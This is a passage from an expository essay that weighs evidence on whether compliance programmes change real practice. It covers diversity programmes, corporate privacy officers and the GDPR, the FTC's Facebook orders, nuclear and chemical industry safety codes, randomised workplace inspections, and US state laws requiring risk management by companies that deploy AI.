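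Later contractors may not have made any gains that could last. *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?*, a Census Bureau working paper, used a design based on Miller's to study firms that won contracts between 2000 and 2014. It found no effect on hiring or on any minority group's share of employment. By then, formal hiring methods may have been common among employers without contracts, or contractors may have learned to satisfy the rules on paper. Miller's result is therefore evidence that an obligation can have lasting effects if it changes practice, but the obligation on contractors may have stopped changing practice by the 2000s.

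### Diversity programmes after the 2025 reversal

On 21 January 2025, President Trump revoked Johnson's order, ending contractors' duty to write affirmative action plans for women and minorities. His own order, Executive Order 14173, directed agencies to have contractors certify that they ran no diversity programmes that broke anti-discrimination law. A false certification could expose a firm to heavy penalties. Title VII remained in force, but officials now used it against some diversity programmes. In February 2026, the federal agency that enforces Title VII went to court to obtain records from Nike for an investigation into possible discrimination against white workers.

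Some large companies had started to retreat before Trump took office. Walmart said in November 2024 that it would stop using the term "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). In January 2025 Meta disbanded its diversity team, and Target ended its diversity goals later that month. Costco kept its programme, and that January its shareholders cast more than 98% of their votes against a proposal for a report on the programme's risks.

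These decisions are a poor guide to how far employers had internalised the programmes. Miller's former contractors could keep their hiring methods without angering the government, whereas employers in 2025 risked an investigation if they kept their programmes. An employer that valued its programme might still have closed it to avoid that risk, so closure is weaker evidence of ceremonial adoption than it would have been in Miller's period. Keeping a programme despite the risk is stronger evidence of commitment than it would have been then.

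An employer can also rename its diversity office and still advertise jobs widely and use the same job tests, or keep the name and stop checking who gets promoted. If the pattern Kalev and colleagues found still holds, women and black employees stand to lose more when a company abolishes the post responsible for progress on diversity than when it cancels diversity training.

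## Privacy law and the work of privacy officers

Privacy law, like anti-discrimination law, gave companies vague duties, and many companies responded by creating the post of chief privacy officer. This officer decides how the company may collect, use and share information about people. For example, a food delivery app may want to keep a record of everywhere its customers have been. The privacy officer may persuade the company to delete each location once the meal arrives, or may just add a paragraph to a privacy policy that almost nobody reads. Two interview-based research projects came to opposite conclusions about how much these officers change what companies do.

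### What leading privacy officers described

In 1994 the management scholar H. Jeff Smith published a study of seven American companies. Their executives rarely considered privacy when choosing new products or technology. Some companies had no privacy policy, and others ignored the one they had. Smith blamed the ambiguity of American law, which protects certain kinds of data, such as credit histories, but leaves many others unprotected. He recommended uniform rules and a government board, which would be closer to the European approach.

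Congress never passed such a law, but by 2012 many companies had a chief privacy officer, and the profession's main association had over 12,000 members. In *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, Bamberger and Mulligan tried to explain why companies had changed anyway. They asked regulators, lawyers, academics, advocates and journalists who the leaders in the field were, then interviewed the people named. The first study covered nine companies, according to Mondaq's *Minding the Gap*. By the time they published *Privacy in Europe* (2013), the project had grown to more than 60 interviews, most of them face to face and some over two hours long. They also read organisation charts, training materials and internal procedures.

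The American officers regarded the law as a minimum. They said their job was to keep up with customers' expectations, which changed with each new product. Executives relied on the officers' judgement because the law was vague. One officer's bosses asked for a wonderful privacy programme and added, "you tell us what that means".

Bamberger and Mulligan's best evidence that this affected the work is how companies assigned staff and responsibility. One company had 20 people working only on privacy and 300 more who handled it within their business units. Executives in those units were responsible for compliance, and the privacy officer could call for an audit. Another company gave managers questions to work through at privacy "checkpoints" in a project. At the delivery app, a trained member of the product team could challenge the location record before anyone built it.

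The officers credited several outside pressures. From the mid-1990s the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, held workshops on online privacy and began using its general power to act against "unfair or deceptive" practices. Forty-five states passed laws that required companies to tell people when their data had leaked, and journalists and advocates could then publicise the leaks. Some of the officers owed their jobs to FTC cases against their employers. As at Tilcsik's funding agency, outside pressure brought in people who wanted the process to work, but these officers joined their organisations near the top.

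For their book *Privacy on the Ground*, Bamberger and Mulligan extended the project to more than 100 interviews in five countries, including some with engineers at the same firms. They told the privacy scholar Daniel Solove that the leading firms in the United States and Germany had built privacy into everyday decisions. Leading firms in France and Spain mostly did what formal compliance required, and British privacy officers also had less influence. The four European countries all applied the same European directive, so it cannot explain the difference alone. Bamberger and Mulligan attribute much of the difference to how regulators behaved and how far each country encouraged a privacy profession. With only five countries, it is hard to separate these causes from other national differences.

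They also describe a change at Yahoo. In 2004 the company gave the Chinese government information that identified a dissident journalist, Shi Tao, who went to prison. After lawsuits and a hostile hearing in Congress, Yahoo strengthened its privacy staff and started a human rights programme. Several years later it fought the US National Security Agency's demands for customer data in a secret court. The law had not changed in the meantime, and resisting the government was costly. But Yahoo had also learned how much public condemnation could harm it, so it is unclear whether the company acted out of commitment or fear of another scandal.

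Privacy officers have a reason to describe their programmes favourably. Bamberger and Mulligan also chose people whom others admired, and they said that the results did not apply to companies in general.

### What engineers and lawyers described

Privacy officers do not write the software, so Waldman (2018), in *Designing Without Privacy*, interviewed the technologists who do and the outside lawyers who draft privacy policies. He interviewed nearly 80 technologists over 16 months in 2016 and 2017, and the article draws on 40 technologists and lawyers. He found some through earlier interviewees and approached others at conferences. Nearly all wanted some anonymity, partly because they might want to work for the same companies again.

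Most of these engineers thought privacy meant either telling users what happens to their data or protecting that data from hackers. One said many of his colleagues believed "if I encrypt the data, it's private". An engineer at the delivery app who thought this way would encrypt the location record and keep it for ever.

Eleven interviewees remembered hearing about privacy only when they joined the company, in one case during a five-minute talk. Several had never met anyone from a privacy team. Engineers settled privacy questions themselves, usually under pressure to make the product faster or add features. Former Google employees described a privacy team that was supposed to work alongside designers but instead reviewed products at the end, mainly for security. One recalled a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead".

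The outside lawyers were no more involved in the design work. Few spoke to their clients' engineers, and one said she wrote privacy policies for the FTC to read, because nobody else read them.

Some of Waldman's evidence comes from the products. Snapchat advertised that its messages disappeared after a few seconds, but until October 2013 it stored videos in an unprotected part of the phone, where a recipient could find and save them. This evidence does not depend on anyone's memory, but Waldman chose his products because they had failed, so they cannot show how common such failures are.

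Waldman broadened this research in *Industry Unbound* (2021), which draws on nearly four years of fieldwork. He observed design work, surveyed staff and read internal procedures. Paul Ohm, who reviewed the book for Jotwell, counts 125 interviews. Privacy impact assessments are meant to identify risks to the public before a project goes ahead. Waldman told Solove that two companies had reduced theirs to a small chart on engineers' desks. At one of them, engineers were told to "just check 'no'" in every box. Privacy staff discussed the assessments in terms of the company's risk of an investigation or a lawsuit, and rarely mentioned harm to customers.

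Waldman does not think these staff were cynical. He spent more than a week with a team that produced many reports, policies and reviews, almost all about giving users more choices. Its members had much broader ideas of privacy and were surprised when he pointed out the difference. In his account, managers set the agenda, control budgets and keep privacy staff away from product decisions, until the staff come to see the permitted tasks as privacy protection. He calls this "coercive bureaucracy". It is closer to means-ends decoupling than to ceremonial adoption, because the staff do the work sincerely.

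Waldman's book has weaknesses as evidence. Douglas (2022), in *Industry unbound*, explains that its first chapter merges more than 100 interviews into composite conversations, which makes it harder to tell how many people held each view. Douglas also objects that Waldman never says what adequate protection would be. Without such a standard, a sceptical researcher can dismiss almost any programme as symbolic.

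### How both findings could be right

The two projects relied on people who see different parts of a company. The American privacy officers knew what their policies required and spent about half their time with regulators, advocates and other outsiders. Each engineer knew what happened in one team. A company with 300 trained employees in its business units may still have many engineers who have never met any of them.

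The studies also covered different companies, but this explains less. Bamberger and Mulligan sought out leaders, while Waldman included start-ups whose executives did not think about privacy at all. But his interviewees had also worked at Google, Facebook, LinkedIn and Uber, which could all afford large privacy teams.

The passage of time alone does not convincingly explain why Waldman's findings differ from Bamberger and Mulligan's. Most of his interviews took place at least four years after their early ones, and by then the professional association had about twice as many members. If more privacy officers meant more privacy in design, he should have found more of it than they did. But the profession's rapid growth may have brought in many people with less authority than the first privacy officers had.

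The most likely explanation is that a company's policy and its product design can differ. A delivery app's board may forbid the sale of location data on the privacy officer's advice, while an engineer sets the app to record each customer's position every ten seconds because the data might be useful later. The officer and the engineer would both describe their work accurately. Bamberger and Mulligan's interviews with engineers partly answer this objection, but those engineers worked at firms chosen for their strong reputation.

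Waldman became more critical of the earlier research. In 2018 he wrote that he was not challenging it, only asking whether privacy officers' ideas had spread through their companies. By 2021 he had concluded that no internal programme could hold a company to account, and that regulators should do the monitoring themselves and judge the companies' products.

Bamberger and Mulligan published their book before Waldman's interviews, so it addresses his findings only indirectly. They argue that a privacy officer needs high rank, contacts outside the company and trained staff in the business units. If they are right, isolated teams like those Waldman found should be expected where officers lack power. The argument is reasonable, but it can't be tested if every failure counts as proof that the officer was too weak. A fair test would measure an officer's authority before examining the products.

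The studies agree more about regulators. Waldman found that companies which had faced strong regulatory intervention were better at building privacy into design. His account of Google fits this finding poorly, because former employees still described privacy work there as a box-checking exercise after the FTC took action against the company in 2011.

Some companies now employ privacy engineers, who are meant to make the code match the policy. Samarin, Narla and colleagues (2025) interviewed 27 of them in the United States and found that their duties, skills and place in the organisation still varied widely.

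### Conduct under the European rules

Researchers can check some of these claims against how organisations behave under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It requires a legal basis, such as consent, for any use of personal data. Many organisations must appoint a data protection officer, and all must assess the impact of high-risk uses in advance. Fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide revenue.

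Consent banners are the easiest part of privacy compliance to measure, because anyone can visit a website. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020) used a program to collect banners from 680 popular British sites that used one of five leading suppliers. Only 11.8% of the sites met three minimal conditions: visitors had to give consent actively, refusing was as easy as accepting, and no boxes were already ticked.

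A cookie banner can look lawful and still have no effect on tracking. In *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance*, Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues (2024) tested about 97,000 websites popular in the EU with a program that read each site's banner, clicked through its settings and compared the choices with the cookies the site then used. Of the sites that let visitors refuse, 65.4% probably still collected data from visitors who refused.

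The program had to infer what each cookie was for, so it will have made some mistakes. The figure still shows that the refusal button often does not work. It does not show deliberate deception, because some site owners may not know that an advertising supplier's code ignores a refusal. Many of these sites have no privacy officer, so the result is better evidence about ordinary website owners than about Bamberger and Mulligan's leading firms.

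People who work in data protection are not much more confident about their field. In a survey of over 1,000 of them that the Austrian advocacy group noyb published in January 2024, 74% thought a regulator visiting an average company would find relevant violations. Noyb campaigns for stronger enforcement, and people who shared its concerns may have been more likely to reply. Still, the respondents had the same professional reasons as Bamberger and Mulligan's officers to think well of privacy programmes.

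Researchers know much less about impact assessments. *Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild* (Iwaya, Alaqra and colleagues, 2024), a literature review, found 45 studies of how organisations use them, only four of which were quantitative. We don't yet know whether the chart on the engineers' desks was typical.

The strongest evidence that the GDPR changed more than paperwork comes from data storage. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024) used seven years of records from a large cloud computing provider to compare European firms with similar American ones. After the GDPR, the European firms stored an estimated 26% less data and did 15% less processing than they would have without it. A firm that had only rewritten its policies would have had no reason to store less. But the records cover all data, not just personal data, and firms may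 have cut back because they feared fines.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, found a less durable change. They tracked more than 27,000 websites' use of outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics companies. In the week after the GDPR took effect, sites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. The overall reduction had disappeared by the end of 2018, but the reduction in advertising suppliers, the category regulators scrutinised most, persisted. This suggests many sites changed their practice only while they expected someone to check.

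### The Facebook orders

In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of telling users that they could keep their information private and then repeatedly allowing others to see it. Under a settlement that became final in 2012, Facebook had to run a comprehensive privacy programme and hire an outside assessor to examine it every two years for 20 years. Facebook chose the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC).

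At the time, an app on Facebook could collect information about its users and their friends. About 270,000 people installed a personality quiz by the researcher Aleksandr Kogan (Abelson, Ledeen and colleagues, 2021, *Blown To Bits*). Facebook later estimated that the data of up to 87 million people had reached Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. In December 2015, The Guardian reported on the consultancy's use of Facebook data. PwC nevertheless concluded, in its assessment for February 2015 to February 2017, that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively.

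The design of the assessment helps to explain this. PwC tested controls that Facebook had selected, starting from a statement by Facebook's management that the controls worked. The danger came largely from what outside developers did with the data after receiving it. The FTC later alleged that Facebook had not screened developers before giving them access, and that it enforced its rules less strictly against those that were financially valuable to it. An assessor could confirm that every developer had agreed to Facebook's rules without checking whether developers followed them.

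In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty to settle FTC allegations that it had continued to mislead users about how much control they had over their personal information, and had used phone numbers provided for security to target advertising. The new order required Facebook to conduct a privacy review of every new or modified product and to set up a committee of independent directors. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had to certify compliance personally. The assessor now had to gather and test evidence independently, and could not rely primarily on management's statements.

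These changes corrected specific faults in the first order, but the remedy was still an internal programme with an outside assessor. Waldman sees this as a case of what Edelman called legal endogeneity. Douglas cites Waldman's example of FTC settlements that require a company's encryption to meet "industry standards", which leaves the industry to decide what the law requires.

After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Facebook also hired four prominent privacy advocates who had been fierce critics of the company. Ohm thinks that they and like-minded colleagues had little success changing the company's direction. His main evidence is the material that the whistleblower Frances Haugen disclosed two years later, though he acknowledges that it was not mainly about privacy.

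In 2023 the FTC alleged that Meta, formerly Facebook, had violated the 2019 order, and reported that the new assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in its privacy programme. These findings suggest that assessment had improved, since PwC, the earlier assessor, had judged the company's controls effective during the Cambridge Analytica scandal. They are weak evidence about whether Meta's engineers value privacy, because the order still required the reviews.

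### If the European rules loosen

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a set of changes called the Digital Omnibus. Companies would have to report a data breach to regulators only if it posed a high risk to people, and they would have 96 hours to report it rather than 72. A common EU list would specify which projects need an impact assessment. The proposal would also narrow the definition of personal data, so that information might not count as personal for a company that has no realistic way to identify the people it describes.

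Changes like these could show which practices survive when legal requirements weaken. If the delivery app passes coded location records to an analytics firm that cannot identify the customers, the firm might no longer have to treat the records as personal data. Bamberger and Mulligan's account implies that a well-run firm would still restrict access and delete old records, because its customers' expectations would not have changed. Waldman's account implies that firms would drop these safeguards once the forms no longer covered them.

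The comparison would be imperfect because most of the GDPR would remain. Multinational companies also often apply a single internal standard everywhere, so some would keep the old practice simply because changing it was inconvenient. Researchers could partly avoid this problem by studying small firms that operate only in Europe. They would also need to record what those firms do before any change takes effect, including how long they keep data and how often impact assessments lead them to change a project.

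## Safety codes in nuclear power and the chemical industry

Companies sometimes write their own safety rules because a disaster at one firm can damage every firm in the industry. American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Ten years later, American chemical companies started a programme called Responsible Care in response to falling public trust. Trust had been falling for years, especially since 1984, when a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. INPO had far more power over its members than the chemical industry's association did.

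### Inspection by other operators

In *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees presents the change in American nuclear plants after Three Mile Island as a surprising success for self-regulation. He calls the operators hostages of each other because another serious accident might turn the public and the government against every reactor in the country, however well its owner ran it.

About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks. The team includes experienced people from other companies' plants. Team members watch operators in the control room, follow maintenance crews and compare what they see with INPO's standards. A visiting supervisor who has replaced the same kind of pump at another plant will probably notice if a crew skips a step. Jack Devanney, a blogger who is scathing about government inspectors, thinks the reviewers' experience explains much of INPO's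 success.

INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). It does not publish the ratings, but the companies' chief executives learn them at a private annual meeting. An executive whose plant was rated poorly has to face colleagues whose own businesses would suffer if that plant had an accident.

The operators also have a financial stake in each other's safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors must contribute. Devanney calls this a "suicide pact". But in 1979 the contribution was at most $5 million per reactor for each accident, so operators probably worried more about losing the right to run their plants. Devanney also says it would be nearly impossible to insure a plant outside INPO.

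The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government agency that licenses reactors and can close them, stands behind INPO. Rees called it the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that INPO normally keeps its findings confidential but has twice given the NRC its assessment of a plant. Both times the NRC then inspected the plant itself, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

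Events at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania show how much INPO depended on this support. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little result. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the owner's board of directors, and the company's two most senior executives left.

INPO's effect on safety is difficult to measure because serious accidents are so rare. Emergency shutdowns, which are more common, fell from about seven a year at a typical American reactor in 1980 to about one by the mid-1990s. But the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators lose money whenever a reactor stops. The figures are consistent with Rees's account but do not show how much of the decline was due to INPO.

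### The corroded reactor at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a crack and eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel. Only an inner lining less than a centimetre thick still held back the high-pressure water.

The corrosion had been developing for years, and staff had seen signs of it. Rust-coloured deposits built up on the lid, and airborne particles clogged the filters of radiation monitors so quickly that staff had to change them every other day instead of monthly. Engineers had proposed cutting openings in the structure around the lid so that workers could inspect and clean it properly, but managers repeatedly postponed the work. The company's own investigation later concluded that managers had put production ahead of safety.

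INPO's teams had visited the plant regularly throughout this period. The NRC did little better. In late 2001 its staff wanted the plant to shut down for inspection by the end of the year, but the agency let it run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general found that the wish to limit the owner's costs had strongly influenced this decision. In 2006 the owner paid $28 million to avoid prosecution over false statements to the NRC about the condition of the lid.

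Davis-Besse had the procedures, peer reviews and regulator that Rees credited with transforming the industry, yet its managers still failed to act when safety was expensive. Other operators had good reason to want the plant safe, but they could press for repairs only if they knew about the damage. After the damage was discovered, INPO and an industry advisory group drew up *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture*, which covers attitudes and priorities as well as equipment.

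INPO and the NRC still work closely together. They jointly prepared the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, in Nuclear News, reports that the NRC's chair appeared at INPO's conference for chief executives in November 2025. Close contact helps the NRC learn what INPO knows, but it may make each less willing to criticise the other.

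### The chemical industry's code

Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Industry polls found that people did not distinguish between chemical companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant, so a careful firm could do little on its own to protect its reputation. Jennifer Nash, who studies trade associations, notes that codes like the chemical industry's have emerged where citizens and government think an industry lacks self-control, cannot be trusted or is inherently unsafe.

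The Chemical Manufacturers Association made Responsible Care a condition of membership. Its six codes covered pollution, process safety, employees' health, distribution, customers' use of products and relations with neighbours, and contained more than 100 management practices. The codes specified what firms had to manage but set no targets. Firms had to keep reducing waste, for example, but could in principle comply by using less paper in their offices.

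Each firm assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment, but no outsider had to check it. The association could expel firms that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law partly explains the weak enforcement, because it often limits how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a collective agreement.

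King and Lenox tested whether members reduced their pollution faster than other chemical firms. They used reports that plants must file each year with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. Then they estimated what a plant of a given size in a given part of the industry would normally emit:

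relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions expected for the plant's size and sector

A plant with a positive score was dirtier than expected, and it counted as improving if its score fell the following year. Comparing each plant with what was expected of it prevents a large plastics factory from looking worse than a small bottler of industrial gases merely because of what it makes.

In 1990, members of Responsible Care polluted more relative to their sector than non-members did, and they then improved more slowly. When King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, membership no longer had a statistically significant effect, but this test relied on the few firms that joined or left during the period. They therefore urged caution about whether Responsible Care made members worse, but were more confident that it had not made them improve faster.

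The chemical industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After Responsible Care began, non-members improved faster than before, while members kept improving at about their old rate, perhaps because campaigners and officials turned their attention to firms outside the programme. Membership may also have hidden poor performance, because a firm that followed the recognised code looked responsible whether or not it had reduced its emissions.

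Members may instead have reported their emissions more accurately, in which case they only looked dirtier in 1990. King and Lenox also did not measure accidents, so Responsible Care may have prevented some that their study could not detect. Accidents matter more than routine emissions in judging a programme that followed Bhopal.

Coglianese and Nash report in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that the association, since renamed the American Chemistry Council, later required members to have outsiders verify their Responsible Care management systems. King and Lenox's data end before this change, so their result does not apply to the certified version. Verification makes it harder for a firm to claim a management system it does not have. But as with ISO 9001, the quality standard, an auditor can confirm that a firm has a system for reducing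 waste without establishing that its waste has fallen.

### Why the results differed

King and Lenox suggest that a code needs penalties from "informed outsiders", people outside the industry who know what each firm is doing. The NRC had this role in nuclear power. Responsible Care had no equivalent, although the EPA separately enforced pollution law.

Shared liability probably also gave nuclear operators a stronger reason to watch one another. A chemical company could suffer from a competitor's bad reputation, but it did not have to pay for the competitor's accident. The nuclear industry also had far fewer companies, so each could follow what the others were doing. Most electricity companies at the time did not compete for customers, which made it easier to share what they knew and recover the cost of safety work through regulated prices.

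Measurement alone does not explain the difference. Chemical companies had to publish their emissions, so outsiders could compare plants in more detail than in most industries, but Responsible Care attached no target or penalty to those figures. INPO kept its ratings from the public, but the people who received them could put pressure on a poor performer.

The two industries differ in so many ways that this comparison can't show which of these factors mattered most. The evidence differs too, since Rees wrote a history of one industry's organisations while King and Lenox analysed emissions. *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, from the National Academies, makes the related point that the advantages of each type of government rule depend on the problem, the industry and the regulator's capacity. Studies of firms under different kinds of pressure within one country's regulatory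 system avoid some of these difficulties.

### Promises under surveillance and under threat

The EPA reduces penalties for companies that look for, report and correct their own violations and take steps to prevent a recurrence. A company that uses this policy in effect promises to police itself. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied which industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act kept that promise between 1993 and 2003.

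Plants were more likely to follow through on a promise to police themselves when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to do so if they had made the promise under an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were also significantly less likely to follow through, so self-policing worked worst at the plants that most needed to improve.

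Frequent inspections and explicit threats are both coercive, but managers may react to them differently. If a paint factory's managers look for leaks because they think a good company should, regular inspections give them a reason to keep going when other work becomes urgent. If they start looking only after a letter threatens a fine, they may do just enough to avoid the fine. Short and Toffel similarly argue that some ways of enforcing the law support managers' own sense of obligation, while others undermine it.

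The difference may partly reflect who makes the promise. In a study of pulp and paper mills described by Coglianese and Nash, Robert Kagan and his colleagues found managers ranging from "true believers", who did more than the law required, to "laggards", who resisted even their basic legal duties. True believers may promise to police themselves without prompting, while laggards may do so only when threatened. Short and Toffel could account for a plant's past violations but could not directly observe its managers' attitudes.

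Regulators still appear to need penalties. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation cannot replace traditional enforcement, and the legal scholar James Salzman told Ruvinsky, in *Virtue or Else*, that there is plenty of evidence that large penalties improve compliance. This is compatible with King and Lenox's argument, because the NRC's power to close a plant can support INPO even if the NRC does not threaten every operator who agrees to an INPO inspection.

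### Laws that required a plan

Regulators can also require a company to plan how it will reduce a risk but let it choose both the method and the goal. Massachusetts, for example, told manufacturers to write plans for using fewer toxic chemicals, instead of limiting their emissions. Fourteen states adopted such rules for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) uses reports from just over 31,000 manufacturing plants across the United States to compare plants subject to these laws with plants elsewhere.

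Plants that were required by state law to plan reduced their toxic releases more than other plants did. They were also more likely to prevent pollution at its source, for instance by using less solvent instead of treating the waste afterwards. These results are better than those for Responsible Care, although both approaches let firms set their own goals. Firms could avoid Responsible Care by staying out of the association, but plants covered by a state law could not opt out.

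Plants under these laws did better for about six years after their state adopted them, but the difference was no longer clear after that. A likely reason is that managers made the easy changes first. While writing their first plan, the paint factory's staff may discover that solvent evaporates from an open tank and fit a lid. By the third plan, they may make no such discovery and may just be copying out the second. The lid stays on the tank, so earlier improvements can last even if planning becomes routine paperwork. Another possible reason is that plants in other states caught up.

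The data come from the plants' own reports, and plants need not report a chemical if they use less than a certain amount of it. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that closer monitoring may raise or lower the releases that plants report, depending on whether regulators can check the figures.

Coglianese and Nash reviewed research on planning rules, industry codes and similar measures. They concluded that these can improve firms' environmental performance, but not reliably enough to become the main way of protecting the environment.

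### Inspections chosen by lottery

The strongest evidence about outside checks comes from California, where the state's workplace safety agency chose some firms in dangerous industries at random for inspection between 1996 and 2006. Random selection avoids overstating the effect of inspections. Many inspections follow a recent accident or a safety complaint, and injuries often fall after an unusually bad year anyway.

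*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the inspecting agency could have chosen but did not. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 18%. The cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales or put firms out of business.

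The researchers took their figures from insurance claims instead of employers' injury logs. Inspectors often tell a firm to keep better logs, so recorded injuries can rise after a visit even if the workplace has become safer. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) said there was evidence that the reduction in injuries lasted at least five years, the longest period the team studied.

Outside pressure had a lasting effect on safety at the firms Levine studied, whereas the improvement in American hospitals during inspection weeks disappeared soon after the inspectors left. Physical changes may explain the difference. If an inspector orders a factory to fit a guard on a metal press, the guard will still protect the operator's hands five years later, but a nurse who is more careful while an inspector watches leaves no such protection behind. Levine suggested that the firms might also have learned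 from the inspectors or become more aware of hazards. The figures are consistent with any of these explanations, so they do not show that managers came to value safety.

The Californian firms were small, with 34 employees on average, and each had a single site. A larger trial of federal inspections covered 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates between 2001 and 2010. Arnold Ventures reports in *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* that serious injuries fell by 3% at workplaces chosen for inspection, over the year of the inspection and the next three, but the result was just short of statistical significance. Inspectors did not reach about a fifth of the chosen workplaces in that time, and they visited about a quarter of those not chosen within three years, which made the two groups more alike.

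The later published study, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%. It also calculated that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by using machine learning to choose where to send inspectors.

### Demonstrating safety and making work safe

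In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, Rae and Provan (2019) distinguish "safety work", which is everything an organisation does mainly to manage safety, such as meetings, audits and risk assessments, from the "safety of work", which is the prevention of injury. A factory can do a great deal of safety work without fitting a guard to a press. Rae and Provan argue that safety work is primarily a performance, although it may also prevent injuries.

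They divide safety work into four kinds: social, demonstrated, administrative and physical. At the factory with the metal press, the manager does social safety work when he or she opens a meeting with a reminder that safety comes first. Preparing a file for a customer's audit is demonstrated safety work, and writing a procedure for using the press is administrative. Fitting the guard is physical safety work, the only kind that changes the equipment itself.

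The other three kinds can still be useful. An audit file may help a company keep a customer, and a clear procedure may stop someone from reaching into the press. But managers can mistake this work for evidence that people are safe. Where it prevents no injuries, it is means-ends decoupling, or ceremonial adoption if staff only sign the forms. *Smoke Screen Safety*, a critical blog post, rejects the whole division, arguing that safety means helping people tackle risk and that none of the four kinds describes this.

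For *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) observed safety staff at work. The staff concentrated on social, demonstrated and administrative work, and struggled to get physical changes made. They often could not say what a task was meant to achieve. When their advice conflicted with line managers' objectives, those objectives took priority. Their position was much like that of privacy officers with no say over product design, and a company could employ many of them without making its machinery any safer.

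Regulators can make this worse if they mostly inspect documents. In *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?*, a talk to Australian workplace inspectors, Provan and Rae (2020) asked them to examine the evidence they rely on when they try to influence frontline work indirectly. An inspector who asks for a risk assessment gives the factory a reason to write a better one. The inspector has to watch a press in use to find out whether it has a guard and whether the operators have taken the guard off to work faster.

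## Companies that use AI under audit and risk-management rules

It is much harder for an outsider to find out whether a company uses software to reject job applicants than for a factory inspector to see whether a metal press has a guard. Finding out whether the software treats applicants fairly is harder still. Several American laws therefore rely on companies to arrange their own audits, risk assessments and notices. These duties fall largely on deployers, organisations that use an AI system, usually made by someone else, in their own decisions or services. For example, a hotel chain may buy software that scores applications for reception jobs, and its recruiters may read only those with high scores.

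### Protection from liability

The hotel chain's lawyers may want a risk-management programme even if its recruiters see no use for one. If a rejected applicant complains of discrimination, the company can cite the programme as evidence that it took care. Some legislatures have written this protection into law by naming a framework for companies to follow, usually the AI Risk Management Framework. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published this voluntary guide to managing AI risks in 2023.

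Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which was replaced before it came into force, would have required deployers to use reasonable care when software helped make important decisions about people. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), a deployer could have demonstrated that care by maintaining a risk-management programme consistent with the NIST framework. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the governor signed the narrower replacement in May 2026, and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

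The new law drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programme and the annual impact assessments, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. Deployers will still have to disclose that they use such software, explain its decisions, let people correct errors and ask for human review, and keep records for three years. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) adds that companies remain liable under existing discrimination laws, so the hotel chain's lawyers may want to keep the programme.

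Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, has a safe harbour for companies in "substantial compliance" with recognised frameworks such as NIST's, according to Greenberg Traurig's *TRAIGA Key Provisions of Texas New Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*. DLA Piper's *Texas adopts the Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025) notes that the act also sets a higher standard of intent for showing algorithmic bias. A company that is careless but means no harm may therefore face little risk under the act whether or not it has a risk-management programme, which weakens the incentive to build a good one.

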